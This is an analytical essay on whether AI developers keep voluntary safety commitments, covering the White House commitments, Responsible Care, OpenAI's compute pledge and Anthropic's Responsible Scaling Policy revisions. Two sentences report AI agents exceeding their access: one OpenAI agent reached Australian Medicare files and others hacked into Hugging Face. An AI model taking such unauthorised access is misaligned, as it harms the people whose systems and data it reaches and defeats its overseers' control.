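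The size of d therefore matters a great deal, and later evidence suggests that it is small. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2010) repeated the low and medium minimums three times with 364 students, and their results largely conflicted with the original ones. They mostly found hidden costs "of low magnitude" and little trust between principals and agents. The students in the three repetitions had different backgrounds, so a quirk of one group is unlikely to explain the conflict.

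The two sets of results are hard to combine into a single estimate. In the original experiment, the loss was about a quarter of the average gift for the medium minimum and half for the low one, but including the repetitions lowers both estimates considerably. Some people probably give less when controlled, but the reduction is usually too small to make control a mistake.

In these experiments "control" meant a compulsory minimum, and nobody inspected anything. Daniel Nagin and colleagues studied monitoring in *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management* (2002), using a company whose call-centre staff raised money. The staff earned more if they reported more pledges, so they had a reason to invent some. When the company appeared to catch fewer false pledges, cheating rose, as you would expect if people respond to incentives. But a substantial proportion did not take advantage of the laxer checks.

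An average can also be the wrong measure. Suppose nine agents give 25 points each and a tenth gives nothing. A required minimum of 10 annoys the nine, who cut their gifts to 20, and forces the tenth to give 10. The average falls from 22.5 to 19, but the smallest gift rises from nothing to 10. A charity would regret this rule. People who fear that one reckless developer could cause a catastrophe should care more about the tenth agent, and might accept slightly less effort from conscientious developers in return for a guaranteed minimum from the least careful.

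### Responsible Care

In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people. In 1988, the American chemical industry's main trade association adopted the Responsible Care programme. Members promised to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. The codes were more specific than a general assurance, but for years the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members that fell short.

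Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories have to report their releases of listed toxic chemicals to a public register, so King and Lenox could compare members' plants with those of other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Companies with relatively high emissions were more likely to join. Members improved no faster than non-members, and there were signs that they improved more slowly.

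In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent relative to comparable plants. They followed plants from 1988 to 2001, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and tried to correct for the fact that members had chosen to join. Pollution in their sample was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing roughly four years of progress. This may be because membership protected a company's reputation and so reduced the pressure on it to clean up.

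The same two economists found almost the opposite for accidents. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which covers the same years, they estimated that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds, so the programme was not just public relations. Members may have used the codes to prevent accidents but neglected them on pollution out of self-interest, since an explosion can kill a company's own workers and wreck its equipment, while neighbours breathe most of the pollution.

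These studies relied on emissions reported by the companies themselves, and no statistical correction fully makes up for the lack of random assignment. The results also come from before the trade association required outside auditors to certify members, a rule in place by the mid-2000s, so they cannot show whether certification solved the problem. There is some reason to doubt that it did, because the auditors certify a company's management system, and a plant can have excellent procedures for recording its pollution and still pollute a lot.

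Other evidence suggests that self-regulation works better when regulators are watching. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), studied American facilities that had committed to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and less likely if they had committed under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record. Surveillance and sincere commitment seem to have worked together, which fits none of the three positions perfectly.

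### From students and chemical plants to AI companies

The students in Santa Barbara kept 79 percent of their promises when they could gain $4 by breaking one. A frontier developer might gain billions of dollars by breaking a promise, so the students' rate is a poor guide to how often a developer would keep its promises. The experiments do make it plausible that making a promise has some influence on the people who run these companies, apart from any penalty for breaking it. How much of that influence would remain with so much more to gain is unknown.

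Companies also make decisions in groups. In *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig paid people according to the die roll they reported. People lied more after discussing the report in a group of three than when they decided alone. This is roughly what Hume expected of political parties. An executive who would feel bound by a private promise may find it easier to break a corporate one if everyone in the meeting agrees that circumstances have changed.

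On the other hand, a developer has more to lose from being caught than an anonymous student does. Its customers, employees and regulators will remember, and journalists compare its conduct with its published policies. These pressures should make it keep promises whose breach would be obvious, but they give less protection where a breach would be hard to see. In those cases, the record of Responsible Care is the more relevant warning. By analogy, developers will probably guard carefully against the theft of their models, which would hurt them directly, and less carefully against harms to strangers.

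King and Lenox could discover that Responsible Care was failing only because the law required every plant to report its emissions in the same units, whether or not its owner had joined. Most dangers from AI are not reported in this way. King and Lenox could also compare members with hundreds of non-members, whereas there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and most of the leading American ones signed the White House accord. Researchers would therefore find it much harder to tell if a voluntary AI programme made no difference.

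The worry that controlling people offends them applies to developers only indirectly, through their engineers. Staff who used to search for dangers nobody had listed might stop once management judged them only on the tests that inspectors count. A rule that covers every developer seems less insulting than one aimed at a particular company, since it doesn't single anybody out for suspicion. The effect was small when the experiments were repeated, so the risk is a reason to let engineers help design the checks and to leave them time for other work, but hardly a reason to do without inspectors.

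## How AI developers have kept their commitments

In July 2023, seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House set up no system for checking whether the companies kept their commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tries to assess this from what the companies themselves had published.

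The study broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping as close as possible to the original wording. One was whether a company had a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and another was whether it protected children. With 16 companies, that made 480 answers. A company got a point only if its own public documents, dated no later than 31 December 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Leaked documents and news reports didn't count.

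OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent (25 of 30 points). Anthropic scored 80 percent, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Apple scored lowest, with 13 percent, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average was 53 percent in the longer version of Wang and colleagues' paper and 52 percent in the published abstract.

Two of the researchers scored every question separately and disagreed on almost a quarter of the answers before the team settled on final scores. Wang and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. If researchers who have read the documents closely disagree this often about whether a company kept its word, the public is unlikely to be able to tell.

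### What a zero means

A score of zero means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence that the company kept its commitment. It doesn't prove that the company broke it, since only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about what they had done.

The lowest average score, 17 percent, was for the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero. (One of the paper's tables has an average of 23 percent and ten companies at zero, because it gives Palantir full marks where the text gives it none.) Some of the companies that scored zero may guard their weights well and keep quiet about it to avoid helping thieves. But for each of the three questions on weight security, at least one company passed, so it must be possible to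 disclose something.

Eight companies scored zero on the commitment to reward outsiders who report flaws in a model. Silence is stronger evidence here that a company has not kept its commitment, because a company that offers such a reward needs to advertise it to attract reports.

A hypothetical example shows how much this difference matters. Suppose that half of all companies keep each commitment, and that a company that breaks one never publishes evidence of keeping it. Suppose 95 percent of companies with a reward scheme advertise it, but only 20 percent of those with a programme against insider threats describe it in public. If a search for a company's reward scheme finds nothing, the chance that it has one falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If a search for its insider threat programme finds nothing, the chance that it has one falls only to about 44 percent.

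### Did the more specific commitments score higher?

If naming an act makes a company more likely to do it, the more specific commitments should have scored higher.

| Commitment | What it asked for | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling AI-made content | Watermarks or records of origin for audio and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 64% |
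| Research on risks to society | "Empowering" safety teams, advancing privacy, protecting children | 55% |
| Information sharing | A forum for sharing standards, and work towards sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support for work on problems such as climate change, and for public education | 35% |
| Red-teaming | Attacks on the company's own models, by staff and outsiders, to find flaws | 35% |
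| Reports from outsiders | Rewards for people who find flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | Secure storage, limited access and detection of insider threats | 17% or 23% |

There is no clear pattern. Offering a reward for finding flaws is about as specific as any commitment in the table, but it scored well below the vague commitment on risks to society. The labelling commitment came first partly because eight of the companies didn't make audio or images and passed most of it by default. The eight that did make them still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment, and six of them helped run the body behind a shared industry labelling standard.

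It was also easier to score points on the vague commitments. Wang and colleagues gave a point for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the commitment. Meta got its point for protecting children by working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. By contrast, a company could get a point on a question about rewards only by offering a reward. So we can't tell from the scores whether companies take specific commitments more seriously.

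Under the public reporting commitment, all 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported their safety evaluations and only five reported the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. These requirements are about equally specific, and all of them called for publication. The obvious difference is that a list of capabilities, unlike a list of successful attacks, helps to sell a model. This looks a lot like Responsible Care, whose members did better on accidents than on pollution.

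A zero here is also stronger evidence of a breach, because the companies had promised to publish. It still doesn't prove one, since the commitments covered only models more powerful than earlier ones and allowed companies to leave out results that would be irresponsible to disclose.

### Commitments that companies kept

Much of the record is favourable. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, access to their models for testing. They were also the only two companies whose red-teaming covered all the dangers on the White House's list. Amazon stated that its Nova models watermarked every image and video they made. Anthropic published a page listing each of its voluntary commitments alongside what it has done about it, and Wang and colleagues recommend this page as an example to the other companies.

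It is much harder to say whether the commitments caused any of this. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for those that signed in September. Two extra months can't explain much of that gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices were already closer to what the White House wanted. A company that already planned to test its models could promise to do so without changing its plans. To measure the effect of the promises, Wang and colleagues would have needed scores from before July 2023 or comparable companies that had not signed, and they had neither.

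Companies' willingness to account for themselves may also depend on who asks. At a conference in Munich in February 2024, 27 technology companies agreed to eight pledges about deceptive AI content in elections, including one to be transparent with the public. The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) reports that 85 percent provided some information when the chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee wrote to them in May 2024. When the Brennan Center, a policy institute with no power over them, asked all 27 in December, 12 responded. The American election was over by then, which may explain some of the drop.

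Across three opportunities to report, the companies addressed an average of 66 percent of the pledges. Some answers were specific, such as Google's mention of a €25 million contribution to a fact-checking fund. But X said its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", which doesn't describe an action that anyone could check. The Brennan Center accepted every claim because it couldn't audit them, so even a good mark shows only that a company said it had kept its pledge.

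### A number that nobody outside could check

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the work over the next four years. (Compute is processing power, which researchers need for experiments and which is always in short supply.)

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given the team the share of computing power it had promised and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

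Sam Altman replied to Leike that the company had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. That August he said OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20 percent of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This differs from the original promise, which concerned a particular team's research problem, because a great deal of ordinary product work could count as a safety effort.

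The pledge specified a percentage, but no outsider knew how much compute OpenAI had secured or how it divided it up. The wording also left open whether the team should get an equal share each year or could be made to wait until the fourth. If insiders had not talked, the public would probably still assume that OpenAI was keeping its promise.

### Missed dates and missing dates

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests. It published one on 16 April. Google had signed the White House commitment to report on its new models, which set no deadline. Google said that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model was generally available.

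Whether the card was late therefore depends on what counts as a release. Google didn't declare the model generally available until June, so by its own reading it published the card two months early. Critics pointed out that the public had been using the model since March. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments, and the company answered that it was fulfilling them. The critics have the stronger argument, because a safety report is meant to inform people about a model's risks before they are exposed to them. A definition of "release" in the original promise would have settled the question.

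The commitment on sharing information has the same gap. In 2026, OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government that one of its agents had gained access to files from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The 2023 signatories had promised only to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments, which set no deadline that the company could be held to.

xAI's case is simpler because there was a date. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all published theirs in the first ten days of that month. xAI published a draft on the opening day, but it applied only to future models that were not yet in development. The company said it would release a revised version within three months.

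xAI missed its 10 May deadline for a new version of the framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed this out within days, and anyone could see it without inside information or a theory of responsible conduct. xAI launched its next major model, Grok 4, in July and published the finished framework on 20 August, more than three months late. It gave no public explanation at the time for missing the deadline.

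### Why a list of broken promises is misleading

All these cases concern fairly specific promises, but they don't show that companies break specific promises more often than general ones, because breaches of vague promises are harder to identify. Suppose developers make ten promises that outsiders can check and ten vague ones, and break three of each. A journalist who goes through the record will find only the three breaches of checkable promises, and the companies will appear to have kept all the vague ones.

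Kept promises also get less attention than broken ones. Few people read about Microsoft publishing its framework on time, so we can't judge from the famous cases what share of their promises companies keep. We can't judge which companies are worst either, because a developer that makes no promises can't break any. For example, Anthropic got bad publicity in 2026 for dropping a commitment to pause that several of its rivals had never made.

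The cases differ in how quickly people found out whether a company had kept its promise. Outsiders noticed xAI's missed deadline within days and Google's missing model card within weeks, but OpenAI's compute pledge stayed in doubt for ten months, until insiders spoke up. It isn't clear how anyone would find out that a company had broken a promise "to develop AI responsibly". This supports part of the strict view, because a specific and verifiable promise gives people an earlier warning that they should stop relying on the company. There is not enough evidence to say that companies are also more likely to keep such promises.

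### Grading the companies instead of their promises

Grading all companies against the same criteria can avoid rewarding those that promise little. The best-known scorecard of this kind is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI but leaves the grading to a panel of outside experts. In the December 2025 edition, the panel graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, got a D or lower. No company got above a D on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity's survival.

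Meta's results depend heavily on the criteria used. It scored 67 percent in Wang and colleagues' study, well above average, but near the bottom of the scale in the index. These results can both be right because a company can do much of what it promised and still do far less than experts think is necessary.

Both exercises depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the companies "themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". They consider this fair because each company has the same chance to improve its score. But a company could raise its score by hiring a good technical writer, while one with excellent security and a cautious legal department would score badly. A high score is therefore stronger evidence that a company is open than that it is careful.

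### The 2026 accord against the lessons of 2023

Wang and colleagues drew three recommendations from the 2023 commitments. Commitments should be precise, stating a goal and the evidence that would show a company had reached it. They should fit what each company does, because it makes little sense to demand protection for model weights from a company that hardly develops models. And the public should be able to verify them, for example through a report from each company six months after signing.

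The White House accord of September 2026 was a chance to apply these lessons. Its promises form four layers: each company's controls on its own models, plus an internal team, an external auditor and a board committee to check those controls.

The accord is more precise than its predecessor on some points, such as whether a company has a board committee, but its central terms are loose. The auditor has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", as the text printed by The Western Journal puts it, and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a weak control that works as designed, an auditor could truthfully report that it is operating as intended. The auditors of Responsible Care had a similar limitation.

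The accord is better targeted, mainly because fewer companies signed and most of them build frontier models. But Nvidia, which is known mainly for its chips, has the same terms as OpenAI. The accord also lacks companies it ought to include. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but didn't sign, the Hindustan Times reported, although Microsoft came fourth in Wang and colleagues' study. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the text is written on behalf of everyone who trains or deploys frontier models, and it is unclear whether the much larger group of deployers will adopt it.

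The accord is weakest on verification. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the text sets no standards for the auditor's qualifications or independence, no testing method and no requirement to publish the audits. The public may therefore have to take a company's word that it passed. This is a step back from 2023, when the companies promised public reports. The accord's one real advance is that an outside auditor would examine the companies' controls.

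Signing the accord seems to give little reason for more confidence that AI will work as intended, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in this. Crowell & Moring note that many AI developers already had internal safety teams, so that part of the accord required nothing new of them. A developer can also have a safety team without listening to it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report, published in the week of the signing, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before its agents hacked into Hugging Face. The 2023 commitments already included "empowering" safety teams, but Wang and colleagues found adequate public evidence of this at only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection.

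The signatories have since made the accord more definite by agreeing to some dates when they met officials at the White House on 3 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet to review compliance.

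These dates answer part of the first recommendation and make it easier to tell whether a company has broken the accord. If a company names its auditor, a journalist will be able to check on 1 January whether it met the deadline. The promise about the board meeting is weaker, because a company that aimed to hold one and failed has technically kept its word. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work with little to measure the controls against. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the signatories will coordinate this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an association that AI companies founded and belong to. The companies will therefore have a large say in the standards as well as choosing who audits them.

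## Anthropic's change from a pause commitment to published goals and risk reports

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards, and replaced it with published goals and regular risk reports. The company more or less argued that it had been wrong to make the promise. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped devise if-then commitments and later led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post on LessWrong. He thought the old commitments had been too rigid, which directly challenges the strict view.

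### The policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), this was a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptably low.

The policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. For example, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined until it knew more. It would pause if it became able to build models that it could not yet protect. It added that other companies' dangerous models would not justify dangerous models of its own.

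Anthropic could always revise the policy. In 2023, it said that it might loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, from October 2024, had a wider exception, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another frontier developer reached a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

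Anthropic also loosened some of its testing requirements. The first version required tests every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It extended the interval to six months so that staff would not have to rush. In March 2025, it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time its models reached the level below.

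In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that few employees could do this and that terrorists were more likely to get help by getting around a public model's safeguards. Anthropic explained each change, but by then someone who had read only the first version of the policy would have been wrong about several of the current terms.

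### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's promise to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever other developers did. Anthropic argued that society's safety depends on all developers together. If one paused while others went ahead, it said, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks every developer should do.

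| If a model could... | Anthropic's own plan | What it recommends for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe |
| Help expert teams make new weapons far deadlier than Covid-19 | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument, but for well-resourced groups |
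| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams | Run experimental security projects, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, and publish externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that neither state-backed thieves nor the company's own chief executive could misuse the model, and that the model itself is unlikely to cause a catastrophe |

Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation in the first row. Its plan falls furthest short of the recommendation in the last row, which covers the most dangerous models. There, Anthropic says it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risks but cannot guarantee safety by itself.

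Anthropic also has to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It calls the contents "public goals" rather than "hard commitments", and promises to grade its own progress openly. One goal was to become better at finding flaws in its safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty program. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it failed to meet it.

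Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that estimates the danger remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger that other companies' models pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

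Version 3.0 required external review of a risk report only if the report covered a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, and left out information that readers needed to judge the risk. The reviewers would see almost everything, could have no financial interest in Anthropic, and would be free to criticise it in public. Karnofsky admitted that the requirement would ideally apply earlier, and said that Anthropic had voluntarily started a review of its first report.

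### What still depends on competitors

The remaining pause commitment, in Appendix A, covers only highly capable models. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument. In that case, it must match their standard before continuing. If a competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could easily copy, Anthropic will try to match it but doesn't have to delay its model.

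Under Appendix A, Anthropic has no duty to delay when one close competitor is careless, or when it can't tell whether one is. These may well be the usual cases. Anthropic says it will often lack the information to know which scenario applies, and Karnofsky points out that companies can't see much of what their rivals use internally. Under version 2.0, by contrast, uncertainty about a model's danger counted in favour of stronger safeguards, because Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below a danger threshold.

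Other developers had already made their safeguards depend on competitors. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, Google DeepMind recommended some safeguards to the whole industry and said it might not adopt them itself unless others did.

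Anthropic's new policy is closer to Google DeepMind's than to OpenAI's. OpenAI's requirements stayed in place until a rival released something dangerous, an event outsiders could see. Anthropic's duty to delay begins only once it has evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind, and outsiders can't see what Anthropic knows about its rivals' unreleased models.

### Four revisions in five months

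Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, when its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. In version 3.1, it clarified that it might pause even where Appendix A did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Trust request an external review whether or not the two conditions held.

In version 3.3, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for new biological weapons. A model must now be able to replace one of the world's few leading specialists, which is harder than significantly helping an expert team. But the weapon now only has to be comparable to Covid-19 rather than far worse.

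The definition of "highly capable" changed more than once. In version 3.0, it meant a model that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one. By version 3.4, the definition was met if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress had doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and seemed likely to accelerate further. Doubling means fitting two years' growth into one, so if effective computing power normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold at the doubled rate.

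If AI tools doubled the speed of research but a chip shortage cancelled out the gain, Anthropic would not count this as a doubling, because steady progress gives no reason to expect acceleration. That is a reasonable way to judge when AI progress might accelerate uncontrollably. But this definition of a doubling also determines when Anthropic has to delay a model or commission a review, and Anthropic both writes the definition and decides whether a model meets it.

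Under version 3.4, Anthropic must disclose every redaction in the public version of its risk reports. But it no longer has to show the complete report to everyone with regular clearance, as it had promised, only to 200 employees. Anthropic explained that some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. The change leaves fewer people able to notice if the public version is misleading.

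### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky thinks the old policy worked well when it set an ambitious target that staff could reach. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make it hard for users to trick its models into helping with biological weapons. Researchers built programs that screen questions and answers, but other teams had to run them cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless requests the programs blocked, and get partner companies to use them too. He believes Anthropic would not have coordinated all this without a public standard that everyone knew it had to meet.

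But people at Anthropic understood the next levels, ASL-4 and above, to require protection against thieves backed by governments, and the company's leaders thought its models might well reach the relevant thresholds within two years. RAND, a research institute, had described its highest standard of security for AI models as "currently not possible". Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make gradual improvements and hope that the deadline never came. Karnofsky also worries that the focus on preventing model theft had led Anthropic to neglect more ordinary security.

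Karnofsky says the old policy put pressure on the people assessing the risks. If they concluded that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds, Anthropic would have to pause or slow down, which could seriously damage the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that its models lacked these capabilities. He doesn't think anyone made an unreasonable call, but he expects assessments to be more honest when a high estimate of risk doesn't automatically trigger a pause.

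A pause might not persuade anyone else. Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. Nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. He thinks that if Anthropic paused in the meantime, governments would dismiss it as alarmist and some competitors would welcome the chance to overtake it.

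An invented example shows when pausing alone would be harmful. Suppose four developers each create an independent 5 percent risk of catastrophe. The total risk is

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%.

If one stops and the other three carry on unchanged, the total risk falls to about 14.3 percent. But if each of the three becomes more reckless and creates a 7 percent risk, the total rises to about 19.6 percent. A pause increases the total risk only if the others' individual risks rise above about 6.6 percent, roughly a third higher than before. That could happen if they no longer felt pressure to match the careful developer's safeguards, but nobody has measured how strong this effect is.

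Karnofsky thinks a pause could be right in some circumstances, but he has little confidence that anyone can specify them in advance. This is Shemmer's argument about incomplete instructions, applied to a company. Karnofsky also says a unilateral pause was never one of his main goals for these policies, and his 2024 proposal included an escape clause for developers whose rivals were catching up.

One LessWrong commenter objected that people were ignoring the financial interests involved. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, so he benefits if it keeps growing. This is a good reason to want other evidence for his claim that rivals would exploit a pause. His account of the pressure to understate risks is more credible, because it embarrasses the company.

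### What people had been told

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models against government-backed hackers. Habryka had thought this level of security was unachievable and that Anthropic would have to change the policy, but he said they dismissed his doubts.

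He also pointed to a public exchange, reproduced by Mowshowitz, in which a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and suggested that the critic hadn't read the policy. As an example, he cited Anthropic's commitment to work out, by the time it reached ASL-3, what would halt development after that level. This appears to be the commitment that Anthropic dropped in March 2025.

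Hubinger answered in 2026 that he had only been explaining the policy's limits, not promising that they would never change. Habryka compared this to a website's operators assuring a worried user that they never share private messages, then changing the privacy policy a week later and sharing them. The operators would have described the original policy correctly, but the user had wanted to know what would happen to the messages.

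Another commenter, aysja, said that people had made career decisions because they expected Anthropic to pause. Ruben Bloom described a longer pattern. He said that in 2022, Anthropic employees told him not to worry because the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. When it did, he said, they pointed to the Responsible Scaling Policy instead.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen few specifics about who promised what, or who made important plans because of those promises. He said he had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. But he accepted that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding commitment to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

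### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Anthropic did not break the terms of its written policy by revising it, because it had reserved the right to make changes and announced this one before any situation would have required it to pause alone. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic did break important promises, but he credits it for announcing the change openly instead of quietly ignoring the policy later.

But if a company can cancel a commitment just before it becomes costly, the commitment guarantees little more than advance notice. Anthropic's employees had encouraged people to expect much more. Those who took a job or supported the company because staff told them it was bound to pause have reason to feel betrayed. By Baier's test, this means they trusted Anthropic rather than merely relied on it. To them, Anthropic did break a promise. It is unclear how many such people there are, because most of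 the evidence is about private conversations.

Anthropic may still have been right to replace the old policy. Mowshowitz says that essentially nobody, even among the harshest critics, wants it to pause only because it once said it would. Habryka thinks it was right to abandon an unworkable policy but should still be held accountable for breaking its promises. On Hinchman's account of promises, Anthropic could even keep faith with the people who relied on it if the new policy served the purpose of the old one, which depends on whether it makes people safer.

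### Is the new policy better for safety?

Karnofsky makes a good case for replacing safeguards that nobody could build in time. Anthropic's security engineers are likely to accomplish more with achievable goals than with a standard they expect to miss, and the Risk Reports could reveal dangers that the old thresholds did not cover. If Anthropic would have abandoned its pause commitment anyway, dropping it early removed little protection and gave other people more time to prepare.

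Karnofsky's case for removing the consequences of a bad assessment is weaker. If staff feel pressure to say that a model is below a threshold, Anthropic could keep the duty to pause and let an independent body decide whether the model is below it. aysja argued that the pressure Karnofsky described casts doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, yet the company responded by committing to less. The same pressure could also return under the new policy, because declaring a model highly capable can still trigger a delay and reporting high risk could alarm regulators and investors.

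Mowshowitz expects the change to make other developers less willing to make sacrifices for safety. Karnofsky thinks it could equally persuade governments that they can't leave safety to companies. Another LessWrong commenter pointed out that laws in California and New York require developers to have and follow safety frameworks, so a framework that promises less could give regulators less to enforce. Anthropic says it deals with legal requirements in separate documents, which may limit this problem.

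The new policy probably improves Anthropic's everyday safety work but protects people less if a model turns out to be extremely dangerous while a careless rival is close behind. People who think Anthropic would never have paused in that situation will consider this a small loss, but anyone who thinks there was even a modest chance that it would have paused, and that others might have followed, should consider it a serious one.

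### What an outsider can now check

Several of the new duties are easier to check than the old promise to pause. Anyone can see that Anthropic has missed a Risk Report if more than six months pass without one. Readers can see where Anthropic has removed something from a report, and a reviewer who has read the full version can say whether the omissions matter. The old promise depended on Anthropic's own judgment of whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were good enough.

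Outsiders can only partly check the roadmap, because Anthropic grades itself. By 2 April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had met two of its goals by launching its experimental security projects and completing an internal report on how it stores data. An untrustworthy developer could easily have done both, so this should hardly change anyone's opinion of whether Anthropic is trustworthy. Anthropic then replaced the first goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves, which should be a better test.

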